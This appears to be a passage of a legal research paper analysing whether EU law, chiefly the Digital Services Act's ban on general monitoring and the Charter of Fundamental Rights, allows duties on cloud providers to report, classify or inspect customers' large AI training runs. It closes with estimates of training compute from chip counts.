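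Coyote's software might have exercised control by setting how, and in what order, drivers saw each other's reports. A cloud company's scheduling software assigns jobs to chips and sets when they run, but it doesn't select among the customer's data or control who sees the results. That seems much closer to a technical and passive role. Batura and colleagues describe one scholarly classification that treats cloud services, like internet access, as remote from the content and completely passive.

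Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, considered a less passive business, selling access to ready-made AI such as face recognition. They found it uncertain whether these companies could claim a host's protection, because the companies supply the models that classify and predict.

Javadi and colleagues mostly leave out infrastructure on which customers train their own models. By their reasoning, plain compute should be the safer case, because the customer brings the model and the provider supplies only the machines. A managed service, in which the provider also supplies the training software and tunes its settings, would be in between.

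Close partnerships could be a bigger problem for providers. In a second 2026 judgment, *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, the Court considered YouTube channels that promoted gambling and shared advertising revenue with Google. Matheson explains that Google had examined each channel's main theme, newest and most-viewed videos, and metadata before partnering with it. Google therefore knew the channels' essential content and could not rely on the hosting exemption.

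If a cloud company's engineers study a partner's code to speed up the partner's training, the company may know too much to be a neutral host for that partner. Many of the largest training runs have been done in such partnerships. Article 8 may therefore give providers the least protection for these large runs, which are the ones that interest regulators most.

A government might force a provider to inspect its customers' models, then argue that the provider now has knowledge, is no longer neutral and so can't object to the inspection. A court should reject this argument, because it would let any sufficiently intrusive duty escape the ban. In the Netlog case, the Court started from the company's existing status as a host and then considered what the filter would require it to do.

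### The provider's meters and the customer's files

Article 8 protects "the information" that a provider transmits or stores. This is better read as information that customers supply, because the Act defines hosting as storing such information, although read literally it could also cover the provider's own records, such as invoices. Article 10, on orders about named customers, also deals separately with data that the provider has already collected to run its service.

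On this reading, the protected "information" includes a customer's code, training data and model parameters, but not the provider's own records of chips rented, hours billed and electricity used, which no customer uploaded. A duty to read code would therefore require the provider to monitor protected information, but a duty to report chip-hours would not.

Javadi and colleagues make a similar distinction for ready-made AI services. A request to a face-recognition service produces metadata, such as the time, the size of the input and the resources used, but also contains the photograph. They point out that providers already monitor some of this metadata for billing.

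The objection is that a provider's own measurements can reveal what the customer is doing. For example, thousands of chips working in step for a month suggest training. This is a good reason to worry about confidentiality, and a court could consider it under the Charter. It is a weaker argument under Article 8, because a measurement doesn't become the customer's information just because someone can infer from it what the customer is doing.

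Traffic between chips is the kind of data for which it is least clear whether the ban applies. A provider that counts the gigabytes passing through its network switches is measuring its own equipment, while one that reads the contents of data packets is monitoring information it transmits for a customer. Software that sorts traffic by its pattern falls between the two. The Scarlet judgment suggests that the ban might cover such sorting, because the Court objected even to identifying the file-sharing traffic. A classification duty would be less likely to breach the ban if it used chip counts and power readings instead of network traffic.

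### What illegal activity would the provider look for?

The other half of Article 8, on searches for illegal activity, could cover a provider's own meter readings, so the distinction between records and customer files doesn't settle whether it applies. That depends on whether the provider would be looking for anything illegal.

The ban usually would not cover the monitoring of AI training, because EU law doesn't prohibit training a dangerous model as such. The AI Act bans certain ways of selling, deploying and using AI. A developer that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, as required, is breaking the law, but the training run itself may be legal.

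A compute provider can't see this offence in a customer's workload. Three customers might each use 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One has notified the Commission, another has not reported a model it is about to sell, and the third is doing internal research that it may not have to report. Their workloads could look identical to the provider, because the cases differ only in what the developers have told the Commission and what they plan to do with their models.

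A duty to report every customer above the threshold would therefore cover mostly lawful activity. The Commission would compare the reports with the notifications it had received and investigate any discrepancies. Although the reports are meant to catch developers who have failed to notify, the providers would arguably not be searching for them. Employers in many countries likewise report everyone's wages to the tax office, and hardly anyone would say that the employers are searching for tax fraud.

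The answer would change if the Commission sent providers a list of notified models and told them to find training runs missing from it. The providers would then be looking for evidence of a breach across all their large customers.

Oddly, if the EU made it a crime to train a large model without a licence, a duty on providers to search for unlicensed runs would fall more clearly under the monitoring ban than a reporting duty does today. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring customers to show a licence before renting the chips. That would be a form of identity check, and the provider wouldn't have to search anyone's workload.

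The same gap makes it harder to order a provider to delete an unreported model. Under recital 12, "illegal content" includes information that the law makes illegal because it relates to illegal activities. But an eyewitness video of a crime, one of the recital's examples, isn't illegal merely because it shows an illegal act. By analogy, a developer's failure to notify Brussels doesn't obviously make the model's parameters illegal content. An authority would probably need a separate power to order their deletion.

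### How the five duties fare

A duty that concerns customers' information can still be lawful if it is specific. The table applies the three questions from the earlier judgments to each duty. The last column also reflects whose information the duty concerns.

| Duty | Has someone else defined the target? | Can the provider find it without judging legality? | Does it leave lawful customers alone? | Likely result under Article 8 |
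|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, if the law lists the details to check | Yes | Yes, apart from paperwork | Allowed |
| Usage reporting | Yes, with a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes, if the authority keeps reports confidential | Allowed |
| Classification | Only if the law lists the signals | Yes | Yes, if a match leads only to a question | Probably allowed with the provider's own measurements, doubtful with network traffic |
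| Inspection | No, unless an authority identifies a particular file or model | No | No | Forbidden as a standing duty |
| Cut-off | Yes, if an official order names the customer | Yes under an order, no on mere suspicion | Only if the suspicion is correct | Allowed under an order, doubtful otherwise |

The Coyote judgment supports the classification duty, because the Court accepted a target that software could identify "without an independent assessment of all stored content", as the law firm Osborne Clarke puts it. A law could similarly require providers to flag any customer that keeps more than 10,000 linked chips almost fully busy for ten days, which is a rule that a program can apply.

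A law that told providers to report "workloads that appear to be large training runs" would be riskier, because each provider would have to decide what a training run looks like. That judgment is technical, and the Court has been more concerned about legal judgments, but in the Facebook case it prohibited "an independent assessment" without limiting the phrase to questions of law. It is also unsettled whether a warning sign alone is a specific enough target.

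Inspection fails mainly because a provider can't simply look up whether a model is dangerous. A model that is good at designing proteins might help make a vaccine or a toxin. The provider's staff would have to test the model, imagine how people might misuse it and decide how much risk was too much, which is very different from matching a known text.

The ban could allow a narrow monitoring duty. If a thief stole a model and the authorities gave cloud companies its digital fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the file, the companies could compare it with the fingerprints of files on their disks. This resembles the search for identical copies of an insulting post. But it would be easy to evade, since changing a single parameter of the model changes an ordinary fingerprint.

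When an authority names a customer to be cut off, the provider doesn't have to monitor anyone, because it only has to find the account and close it. But if the law fined providers for failing to cut off dangerous customers and left them to work out who was dangerous, a cautious provider would have to watch all its customers to protect itself. Courts would look at that practical effect, as they did with Netlog.

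### Would it help to monitor only the largest customers?

A legislature might answer many of these objections by limiting its law to a few very large customers. The music filters covered every user, whereas a law for customers using more than 10^25 FLOP would leave out nearly all the universities, hospitals and small companies that rent a few chips. The threshold is also an objective measure with some connection to risk, and the provider could identify these large customers from its invoices. On this view, the law is specific because it applies only to a small, defined group.

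The opposite view is that a provider that has to examine everything three companies store is still monitoring those companies generally. It relies on the Court's objection in the Scarlet case to monitoring "all the data relating to each of its customers". For Senftleben and Angelopoulos, a duty is lawful only if it specifies the likely infringers as well as the target, and a company isn't a likely infringer just because it is big. The phrase "in a specific case" in recital 30 also seems to fit one investigation better than a permanent category of customers.

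Counting the customers covered can also understate a law's reach. Suppose a specialised AI cloud has 200 customers and 50,000 chips, and its three largest customers rent 45,000 of those chips. A law that covers only those three affects 1.5 per cent of customers but 90 per cent of the chips. If the three also own most of the stored data, the provider would have to monitor "almost all" of the information on its servers, which was the Court's objection in Netlog.

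Both arguments are reasonable, but they suit different duties. If the law only requires the provider to count chips or watch for listed signals, selecting by size narrows the duty considerably, and a court would probably accept it. Selecting by size narrows an inspection duty much less, because the provider still has no defined file to look for and no reason to suspect the company. To justify inspection, an authority should have evidence about the particular customer and tell the provider what to look for.

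### Could another law displace the ban?

The AI Act doesn't override the ban in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, because Article 2(5) of the AI Act preserves the chapter that contains it. That chapter is titled "Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services", which counts against any argument that Article 2(5) preserves only liability rules and that the ban isn't one. Even without Article 2(5), the AI Act wouldn't override the ban, because it has no clause requiring compute providers to monitor training.

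The closest provision in the AI Act concerns "high-risk" AI systems. As Meyers and colleagues explain, companies that supply inputs to such systems must agree in writing how they will share information and help the company responsible for the system. It is doubtful whether rented chips count as such an input. Even if they do, the duty would be to cooperate with a customer, not to report one to the authorities.

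An exception to the ban in a later EU regulation would have to be thorough. Under recital 10, the Digital Services Act continues to apply to matters that other EU laws with the same objectives don't fully address. A new law that created a reporting duty without addressing customers' files might therefore leave the ban on inspecting them in place. Lawmakers could argue that preventing dangerous AI is a different objective, but an explicit exception would be simpler.

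Member states have less room, because Recital 9 of the Digital Services Act rules out extra national requirements on matters the Act already covers. It allows national laws that pursue other legitimate aims, which might include AI safety, but those laws must still comply with EU law, including Article 8 of the Act.

A national law also has limited reach across borders. The Coyote judgment confirmed that online services are in principle subject to the law of the member state where the company is established. Germany, for example, couldn't use a general statute to make an Irish cloud company classify its customers' workloads. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Germany could take an individual measure against a specific service for reasons such as public security. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) notes that these reasons include national security and defence. The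 measure must be proportionate, and before taking it Germany must ask Ireland to act and must notify both Ireland and the Commission, except in urgent cases.

An order for information about one named customer is easier to issue. Under recital 38, such an order doesn't normally restrict a company's freedom to provide services across borders, so an authority can skip the procedure for such restrictions.

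The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security when it makes private companies process data. The Court held this in *Privacy International* (2020), which was about a British law that required telecoms companies to pass bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. An agency that gathers information itself, without imposing duties on companies, may be in a different position. The case concerned a directive on privacy in communications, so applying it to Article 8 is again an inference, though a fairly safe one.

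### An invented Irish statute

Suppose Ireland passed a Large Training Runs Act for compute providers established there. The statute has three clauses:

- **Identity.** A provider must verify the identity and owners of any customer renting more than 1,000 advanced AI chips.
- **Reports.** Each month, it must report every customer whose billed chip-hours could have produced 10^25 FLOP at top speed.
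- **Inspection.** It must examine the code and training data of every customer it reports, and suspend any that appears to be developing a dangerous model.

A provider in Dublin rents a new customer virtual machines with 10,000 H100s, along with disks. At top speed, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, so the customer will appear in the next monthly report even if it is only running a chatbot.

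The provider is probably an intermediary, because it stores the customer's files and nothing suggests that its engineers have examined them. Its claim to that status would be weaker if it leased bare machines, and it would have no claim if it were training a model of its own.

The identity and report clauses concern neither customers' information nor a search for illegality, because they use company papers and billing records, and renting 10,000 chips is legal. The inspection clause plainly concerns the customer's information, so it doesn't matter that developing a dangerous model isn't in itself illegal.

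The inspection clause probably imposes a general duty to monitor. It applies to few customers, but it covers everything they have stored and leaves the provider to decide what "dangerous" means. Ireland could argue that the threshold makes the duty specific, but the threshold only identifies customers who have rented a lot of computing power. The provider would still have to read the files of a chatbot company that nobody suspects of anything.

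No other law displaces the ban. The AI Act doesn't authorise the inspections, and an Irish statute can't override an EU regulation. Calling the statute a national security law wouldn't change this, because private companies would be doing the inspecting.

Article 8 therefore blocks the inspection clause, and the power to suspend customers fails too because it depends on what the inspections find. The identity and report clauses can stay, as long as AI safety counts as a separate aim from those of the Digital Services Act. Ireland could keep the power to suspend customers by letting a public authority investigate and then name the customer. If the EU adopted the whole statute as a regulation, with an express exception to Article 8, the provider in Dublin would have to challenge the inspections under the Charter instead.

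## Privacy, encryption and what the Charter allows

If the EU turned the invented Irish statute into a regulation and exempted it from Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the Charter would still apply. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU monitoring law under the Charter, a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's calls and connections for at least six months. Granger and Irion (2014) credit the ruling with introducing a "strict scrutiny" test for EU laws that seriously interfere with important Charter rights.

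### The five steps of Article 52(1)

Few Charter rights are absolute. Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting them, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *CJEU Case C-817/19* (2022), went through those conditions in order. Lawyers call the case Ligue des droits humains. It concerned a directive that makes airlines send booking data on everyone flying into or out of the EU to national units, which screen the data for terrorists and serious criminals. The steps are roughly these:

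1. Legal basis: the law itself must define how far it limits the right, although its wording can be open enough to cope with changing circumstances.
2. Essence: the law must leave the core of the right intact.
3. Suitability: the measure must help to achieve an aim that the EU recognises, such as fighting serious crime.
4. Necessity: the measure must go no further than the aim requires. For personal data, the Court asks whether it is "strictly necessary".
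5. Balance: the more serious the interference, the more important the aim has to be.

The Dublin provider's duty to report large customers easily meets most of the Charter's requirements. The law sets a clear threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The reports reveal little beyond who rented how many chips, and they would help the Commission find models that developers hadn't declared.

The inspection duty already has a problem at the first step, because it leaves the provider to decide what "dangerous" means and therefore how far to search. Better drafting could fix that, but the second step is harder to pass. The passenger directive left the essence of privacy intact because booking data concern only one part of a person's life and the directive forbids the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. But in a 2015 case about data transfers to the United States, the Court held that giving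 authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. An AI company's disks may well hold such content, such as users' conversations with its chatbot.

The last step depends heavily on the law's aim. The Court accepts that fighting serious crime can justify serious interference, but fighting "criminality in general" justifies only minor interference. A developer that fails to notify the Commission of a large model has broken an administrative rule, and it would be hard to defend reading every cloud customer's files to detect that. Stopping someone from building a biological weapon is a far weightier aim. Even then, the Court requires objective criteria that connect the data with the aim, and a FLOP threshold connects them only loosely. A lawyer challenging the regulation would quote Erben and colleagues, who criticise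 the 10^25 threshold as too low.

### Software that screens everyone

After Digital Rights Ireland, some governments argued that the ruling did not affect their national retention laws, according to *The Anti-Money-Laundering Directive and the ECJ’s Jurisdiction on Data Retention*. The Court rejected that argument in Tele2 Sverige (2016), holding that member states may not require general and indiscriminate retention of phone and internet records to fight crime.

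La Quadrature du Net (2020) is closer to a classification duty. French law allowed the authorities to make telecoms companies run software that searched all their customers' traffic and location data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. Although the software identified nobody until it found a match, the Court treated the analysis as general and indiscriminate because it screened everybody's data.

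The Court did not ban it outright, though. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) mentions an exception for a member state facing a serious threat to national security. For automated analysis of this kind, the judgment set these conditions:

- The threat must be genuine, and either present or foreseeable.
- A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the decision to use the analysis.
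- The analysis may last only as long as strictly necessary.
- The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.
- A person must re-examine each match before the authorities take any measure against the individual concerned.

A legal assessment for the German Bundestag (2021) applied the same conditions to the scanning of private messages. It concluded that states may not use such analysis permanently to detect crimes, even the sharing of child abuse images.

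If all these conditions applied to AI training, a permanent duty to classify every customer's workload would be unlawful. A government might reply that dangerous AI is a national security threat, but in the passenger case the Court distinguished such threats from the "general and permanent risk" of serious crime. The worry that somebody will eventually train a dangerous model looks like a general and permanent risk. Intelligence that a particular group is preparing to do so soon would be a much better basis for monitoring, though it would justify only months of it.

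Some judges have criticised this line of cases. Charleton argues in *EU data nullification* that the Court protects "excessively abstract rights" and so weakens the protection of concrete ones. He sits on Ireland's Supreme Court but was writing in a personal capacity. One of the later retention rulings arose from an Irish murder conviction that had relied on phone records.

The Court has since become less strict about data that only identify someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) allowed a French copyright authority to identify the person behind an internet address, provided there were safeguards against building a detailed picture of that person's private life. This ruling helps the case for an identity duty.

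### Five wrong matches out of six

The units that screen air passengers also use software, and its results were poor. In 2018 and 2019, staff reviewed the people it had flagged and found that at least five out of six were wrong matches. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not reject the system for these errors, since the software had also found some passengers who did pose a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on people checking the matches properly. No authority may rely on the software's result alone to take a decision that significantly affects a passenger.

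If a compute provider's software flagged 30 customers and was wrong as often as the passenger system, it would have flagged 25 of them by mistake. The Charter could still allow a law under which someone calls all 30 to ask what they are doing, but it almost certainly would not allow one that suspended them automatically.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. Part of its reasoning was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, wording that a law on AI training could omit. The rest of its reasoning would be harder to avoid, because Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy, and a person can't properly contest a match in court if nobody can work out why the program flagged them.

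This matters for classification because machine learning is an obvious way to recognise workloads. Even if a provider froze its classifier after training so that the criteria no longer changed, it might still be unable to explain why a workload matched. A short published list of signals, such as cluster size and how long the chips stay busy, would be legally safer, even if it detected fewer training runs.

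Several other requirements in the ruling would be sensible in a compute law. The screening criteria must take account of circumstances that clear a person as well as those that incriminate them. For a compute customer, a notification already filed with the Commission might count. The authorities must review the criteria regularly to reduce wrong matches. They may not use the data for purposes the directive doesn't list, so by analogy they shouldn't use reports collected for AI safety in a tax investigation. They also may not keep data on all passengers for five years, because after the first six months they need some objective sign that a particular passenger poses a risk. By that standard, the seven-year retention period in California's SB 1047 looks long.

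### When the customer is a company

The analogy with air passengers is considerably weakened because the customers who rent 10,000 chips are nearly always companies, not people. In 2010 the Court held that a company can rely on the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection for data about itself only if its official name identifies a person. A record that a company kept 10,000 chips busy for three weeks is not normally personal data.

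The telecoms rulings also rest partly on a directive that protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and renting out chips is not usually a communications service. So the Court would have no obvious reason to require a serious national security threat before a provider could report how many chip-hours a company uses.

EU law still protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities. The Court confirmed this in a 2020 case about tax information in Luxembourg, along with the right of a company ordered to hand over information to challenge the order in court. The freedom to conduct a business also applies. Most of the procedural safeguards from the passenger ruling therefore seem likely to apply here too, including clear criteria, human review before any serious consequence and access to a judge, though the strictest limits on when monitoring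 may happen at all probably don't.

The logs can become personal data, for example when a researcher rents chips in their own name. Access logs can show when a particular engineer was working, and network traffic to a chatbot can reveal something about its users. An identity duty always involves personal data, because the provider has to record who the owners are.

In November 2022 the Court struck down an EU rule that had opened national registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public, finding it a disproportionate interference with privacy. It did not object to the registers themselves or to the authorities' use of them. A compute law could therefore require providers to collect owners' details and show them to an authority, but a requirement to publish them would risk being struck down too.

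The closest European precedent for a search of the company's files comes from Norway, where tax inspectors demanded a copy of an entire server that three companies shared, including material irrelevant to the audit. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, accepted that this interfered with the companies' rights but found it justified. The inspectors were auditing an identified company, and there were safeguards on how they handled the copy. European human rights law can therefore permit a broad search of business data, but the decision gives much less support to a private firm searching every large customer with no audit and no suspicion.

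### Banks already monitor everyone

The best argument for monitoring compute customers is that EU law already makes banks do something more intrusive. Banks must collect information about their customers, watch their transactions and report suspicions of money laundering to the authorities. According to EDRi's *Outsourcing crime control* (2026), a guest article by the campaign group Privacy First, banks do this by analysing all transaction data with tools such as artificial intelligence. A bank statement can reveal a person's illnesses, politics and religion. If that monitoring is lawful, the argument goes, counting a company's chips should be lawful too.

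The banking rules may be unlawful too. Researchers at Télécom Paris argue that Digital Rights Ireland and Tele2 make it illegal to analyse all the transactions of all bank customers. They also doubt that anyone can show the system to be "genuinely effective", because banks get too little feedback on which reports lead to results. EU law also requires banks to keep their records for five years after a customer leaves, even if the customer never did anything suspicious, which is in tension with the passenger ruling.

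The Court does not appear to have ruled directly on whether a duty to monitor every transaction is compatible with the Charter. So the duty remains in force partly because no one has yet challenged it successfully, which is weaker support than a judgment upholding it.

There are also better reasons to treat banks differently from phone companies. A bank takes part in every payment and has to know the amount and the recipient to move the money, so the monitoring uses records it already needs. A bank that moves the proceeds of a crime also helps to launder them, which gives it a responsibility that a phone company doesn't have for its customers' calls. And EU law defines the crime of money laundering.

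The banking rules also follow a "risk-based" approach, with stricter checks where the risk is higher. The Court considered this approach in 2016, after three Spanish banks had closed the accounts of Safe Interenvíos, a company that sent its customers' money abroad. Safe had refused to give the banks data about those customers, citing data protection. Nexus Security's *The CJEU’s ruling in Safe Interenvios addresses issues of money laundering* explains that the Court let Spain treat international transfers as a higher-risk activity even though they were not on the directive's own list. Under the judgment, the stricter checks must still be proportionate to an assessed risk. A similar dispute could easily arise over compute if a cloud company rented chips to a reseller and then asked who the reseller's customers were.

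The comparison with banks works well for usage reporting. Like a bank, a compute provider already needs the figures it would report, and chip-hours are far less revealing than a list of payments. The comparison works moderately well for classification, since a bank also looks for patterns in its records that don't fit what it knows about the customer. The main difference is that the pattern a bank looks for suggests a crime, whereas training a large model is legal. A court would probably want lawmakers regulating compute to produce evidence of the danger, which bank regulators rarely have to do because few people dispute that money laundering is harmful.

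The comparison between banks and cloud providers doesn't support requiring providers to inspect customers' AI training. EU law requires national registers that show who holds safe-deposit boxes at banks, but it doesn't require banks to open every box and decide whether the contents are dangerous.

*Mass Surveillance of Financial Data*, a doctoral project at the Max Planck Institute, warns less about bank screening itself than about financial reports that bypass the normal rules of law enforcement. Letting an intelligence agency freely search a database of compute reports would raise the same concern, however modest each report was. The Charter test would apply separately to the collection of the reports and to each authority's access to them.

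### Files the provider cannot read

Apart from any legal challenge, an inspection duty is hard to carry out because cloud companies have spent years limiting their own ability to see what their customers are doing.

Encryption has long protected data on disks and in transit. Some customers hold the encryption keys themselves, so the provider stores files that it can't open. But ordinary software has to decrypt data in a machine's memory to compute with them, and whoever controls the machine could in principle read them there. *Confidential computing* protects data in memory too. The processor sets aside an isolated environment, encrypts its memory and locks out everyone else, including the provider's administrators. Before releasing the keys, the customer's software can check a signed statement from the hardware that the protection is on.

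*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a study of American constitutional law, found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered both customer-held keys and confidential computing. On Amazon's system, for example, staff who maintain a machine can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Microsoft promises customers that it doesn't build back doors or give any government its encryption keys.

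Encryption and confidential computing do not stop a provider from counting chips and hours, so they hardly affect usage reporting. But they would make a duty to inspect impossible to perform for some customers. To make inspection possible, lawmakers could require customers to hand over their keys, make providers build a way in, or forbid large customers to use confidential computing. Each of these measures would weaken a protection that also guards valuable AI models against theft. If one aim of the law is to keep dangerous models away from criminals, this added risk of theft counts against the measure at the suitability step of the proportionality test as well as in the final balance.

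### Podchasov and the back door

The most important European ruling on forced decryption came in a case against Russia. Russian law required "internet communications organisers", such as messaging services, to store all users' communications and to give the security services what they needed to decrypt them. In July 2017 the Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to provide this decryption information for six telephone numbers, which it said belonged to suspected terrorists. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't decrypt its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" for six people without weakening the encryption for everyone.

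One of those other users, Anton Podchasov, took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights. He couldn't show that anyone had read his messages, but he didn't have to, because the law exposed every user to that possibility. Russia argued that the order concerned only the six suspects and that a judge had approved it, but it didn't rebut Telegram's technical point. The judges therefore accepted that creating a means of access for the security services would affect all users.

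On 13 February 2024 the judges found a violation of the right to private life and correspondence. According to Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024), the ruling means that weakening the encryption of all citizens "cannot be justified". The judges noted that investigators have other methods, such as examining a suspect's seized phone. *Statutory Requirements for Communications Service Providers to Decrypt Online Communications* (Chiara, 2024) reads the judgment as finding that the essence of the right was impaired, in which case a similar measure would fail the EU Charter's test at the second step.

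The EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Strasbourg court applied in Podchasov. But when a right appears in both the Charter and the Convention, the Charter protects it at least as strongly as the Convention does, so the Court of Justice would take the ruling seriously.

It is less certain how much the ruling protects an AI company. The case was about private messages, and a company's training code is further from the core of private life. The judges also dealt only with end-to-end encryption, not with the scheme Telegram uses for ordinary chats, in which the company's servers take part.

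The technical reasoning in Podchasov carries over to only some kinds of order. If each customer holds its own key, an authority can order one customer to hand over its key without making anyone else's data less secure, which is closer to an ordinary search. The reasoning does apply to a back door in the confidential computing hardware, because it would open every machine of that type, including those that hospitals and banks rent. A ban on confidential computing for customers above 10^25 FLOP would fall between the two. It would break nobody's encryption but would withhold it from a few large companies, and no European court seems to have ruled on anything like it.

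### From processor to controller, and from landlord to rival

Inspection would also change the provider's role under the GDPR. A compute provider is usually a processor of the personal data in its customers' files, and the customer is the controller because it decides what the data are for. But the GDPR assigns these roles separately for each use of the data. A provider that searched a training dataset for signs of danger would be pursuing a purpose that wasn't the customer's, so it would probably become a controller for that search. A statute could settle who the controller is by naming one.

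As a controller, the provider needs its own legal basis, which the statute could supply, and a stronger one for sensitive data such as medical records. It must normally tell people that it is using their data, although there are exceptions where this would take disproportionate effort. A dataset scraped from the web may mention millions of people whom the provider has no way to contact. Since the Russmedia judgment, a company that counts as a controller can't use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under the GDPR. Javadi and colleagues warned that monitoring customers more closely, even voluntarily, could expose a provider to more liability.

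Little of this affects the duties to identify customers and report their usage. A provider is normally already the controller of its customers' account details and invoices, because it decides to keep them for its own business purposes.

The files also contain trade secrets. EU law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as an AI developer's training methods and model parameters. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows laws that require disclosure to public authorities in the public interest, so this protection does not rule out an inspection duty. But it does weigh against one, especially as Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop AI models themselves and would have to read their competitors' code. A provider could separate its inspectors from its researchers, but its customers would have to trust that separation.

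There is also a less intrusive alternative, and a measure usually fails the necessity test when one exists. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can in certain circumstances evaluate a general-purpose model itself and ask the developer for access to it, including its source code. Its officials must keep what they learn confidential and have no competing product to sell. Lawmakers would have to explain why a provider that competes with its customers should inspect every large customer's models first, without any particular suspicion. Their best explanation would be that the Commission won't evaluate a model that its developer hides, but usage reports would help it find such models without anyone opening a file.

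### A different route to a similar answer in the United States

Lu divides the duties in much the same way under the American constitution, but by quite different reasoning. She expects courts to accept duties to report objective facts, such as how much compute a customer used and when. She has serious doubts about duties to judge whether a model could be dangerous, and thinks forced decryption would probably be unconstitutional.

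The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches only when the government conducts them, so it doesn't stop a cloud company from scanning its customers' files for its own business reasons. If the company scans them mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent. American courts have considered this for child abuse images, which companies must report if they find them but don't have to look for. Because the companies don't have to look, courts have generally let their searches stand. Lu thinks a rule limited to training runs that a provider already knows about would be similarly safe. If a law made providers search training data, which they are not known to do now, it would be hard to argue that they were searching for their own reasons.

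Customers also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the "third-party doctrine", Americans generally have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this to the numbers a telephone customer dialled, and Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours the same way. She argues that encrypted files are different, because a customer who encrypts them has deliberately stopped the provider from reading them. Courts have not settled this, and they disagree about whether a customer who accepts a company's terms of service gives up some privacy.

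The third-party doctrine has no real equivalent in the EU. Digital Rights Ireland protected the kind of records that the US Supreme Court had left unprotected. A person who rents chips in their own name therefore has more privacy in their usage records in the EU than in the United States, though the difference may be small for a company.

Lu also argues from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. The government can usually make a business disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is not excessive. An opinion on whether a customer's model could help hackers is not such a fact, so courts would examine a duty to give that opinion more strictly. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 is loosely worded and could face this stricter review.

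On forced decryption, Lu argues that writing code is speech, so a government that orders a company to write a back door is making it say something against its will. This is the weaker part of her case, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely performs a function, and several scholars put encryption software in the second group. The best chance to settle the matter came in 2016, when Apple refused to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court could decide.

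In Europe, a provider would base the same complaint on the freedom to conduct a business, which is easier to invoke but also easier for a legislature to limit. The customer's right to privacy, supported by Podchasov, would be the stronger argument.

Lu recommends that lawmakers stick to objective usage figures. She acknowledges that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information, and that the easiest figures to collect may not be the best indicators of danger.

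## What providers can detect and what they would miss

Under the Charter, a monitoring duty must help achieve its aim, so how much a compute provider can learn without opening a customer's files is a legal question as well as a technical one. A provider can work out quite reliably how much compute a customer could have used, but it has more trouble telling training from other work. Neither kind of information shows whether a model is dangerous.

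### What a provider can see from outside

Providers collect technical data on their customers' workloads for ordinary business reasons, such as billing, detecting fraud and fixing faults. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers to work out what data they have:

| Signal | What it can show | Do providers already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how the network links them | Whether the customer could run a large training job at all | Yes, to set up the machines |
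| Hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, for billing |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Whether the job serves outside users, or works with machines elsewhere | Yes, and some charge for it |
| Power draw | How hard the machines are working, and in what rhythm | Some do |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | Some do |
| How busy each chip's processing cores and memory are | Whether the work is steady or comes in bursts | Some do, but it is hard to collect on bare metal |

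The signals are more useful in combination. A large training run typically keeps its chips about equally busy for weeks, moves data between machines in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. A chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of people using it, and the data centre constantly receives their questions and sends back answers.

A climate simulation can look more like training, because it also keeps many linked machines busy. It usually needs more precise numbers than AI does, and counters on the chips can record the precision. But Heim and colleagues say it is unusual to collect that much detail about an individual customer.

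On bare machines, a provider can't easily read those counters, but it can still measure power and network traffic.

### An upper limit on training compute

The formula for total compute, C = N × L × H × U, also shows how many chips a training run needs:

N = C ÷ (L × H × U)

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip averages 40 per cent of its top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. One chip then performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the developer needs about 3,200 chips.

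A provider that doesn't know the 40 per cent figure can assume that the chips ran at full speed. For 3,200 chips over 90 days, this gives a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the true amount. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent of full speed as typical for large models, so the ceiling will usually be 1.7 to 5 times the true amount.

Reports based on such ceilings would include many customers who never came near the threshold. A customer with 1,300 of the same chips for 90 days would have a ceiling just above 10^25 FLOP, but at 40 per cent utilisation it could have performed only about 4 × 10^24. The reports would not miss any customer who crossed the threshold on a single provider's chips, because a customer whose ceiling is 5 × 10^24 can't have performed 10^25 FLOP there, however it disguised the work.

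This holds only if the provider uses the right top speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally regardless of precision, so a ceiling based on the 16-bit speed could be too low for a customer training partly in 8-bit. The law would have to specify which speed to use, because the assumptions make a large difference. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent of top speed. With the H100's 16-bit speed, the formula gives about 38,000.

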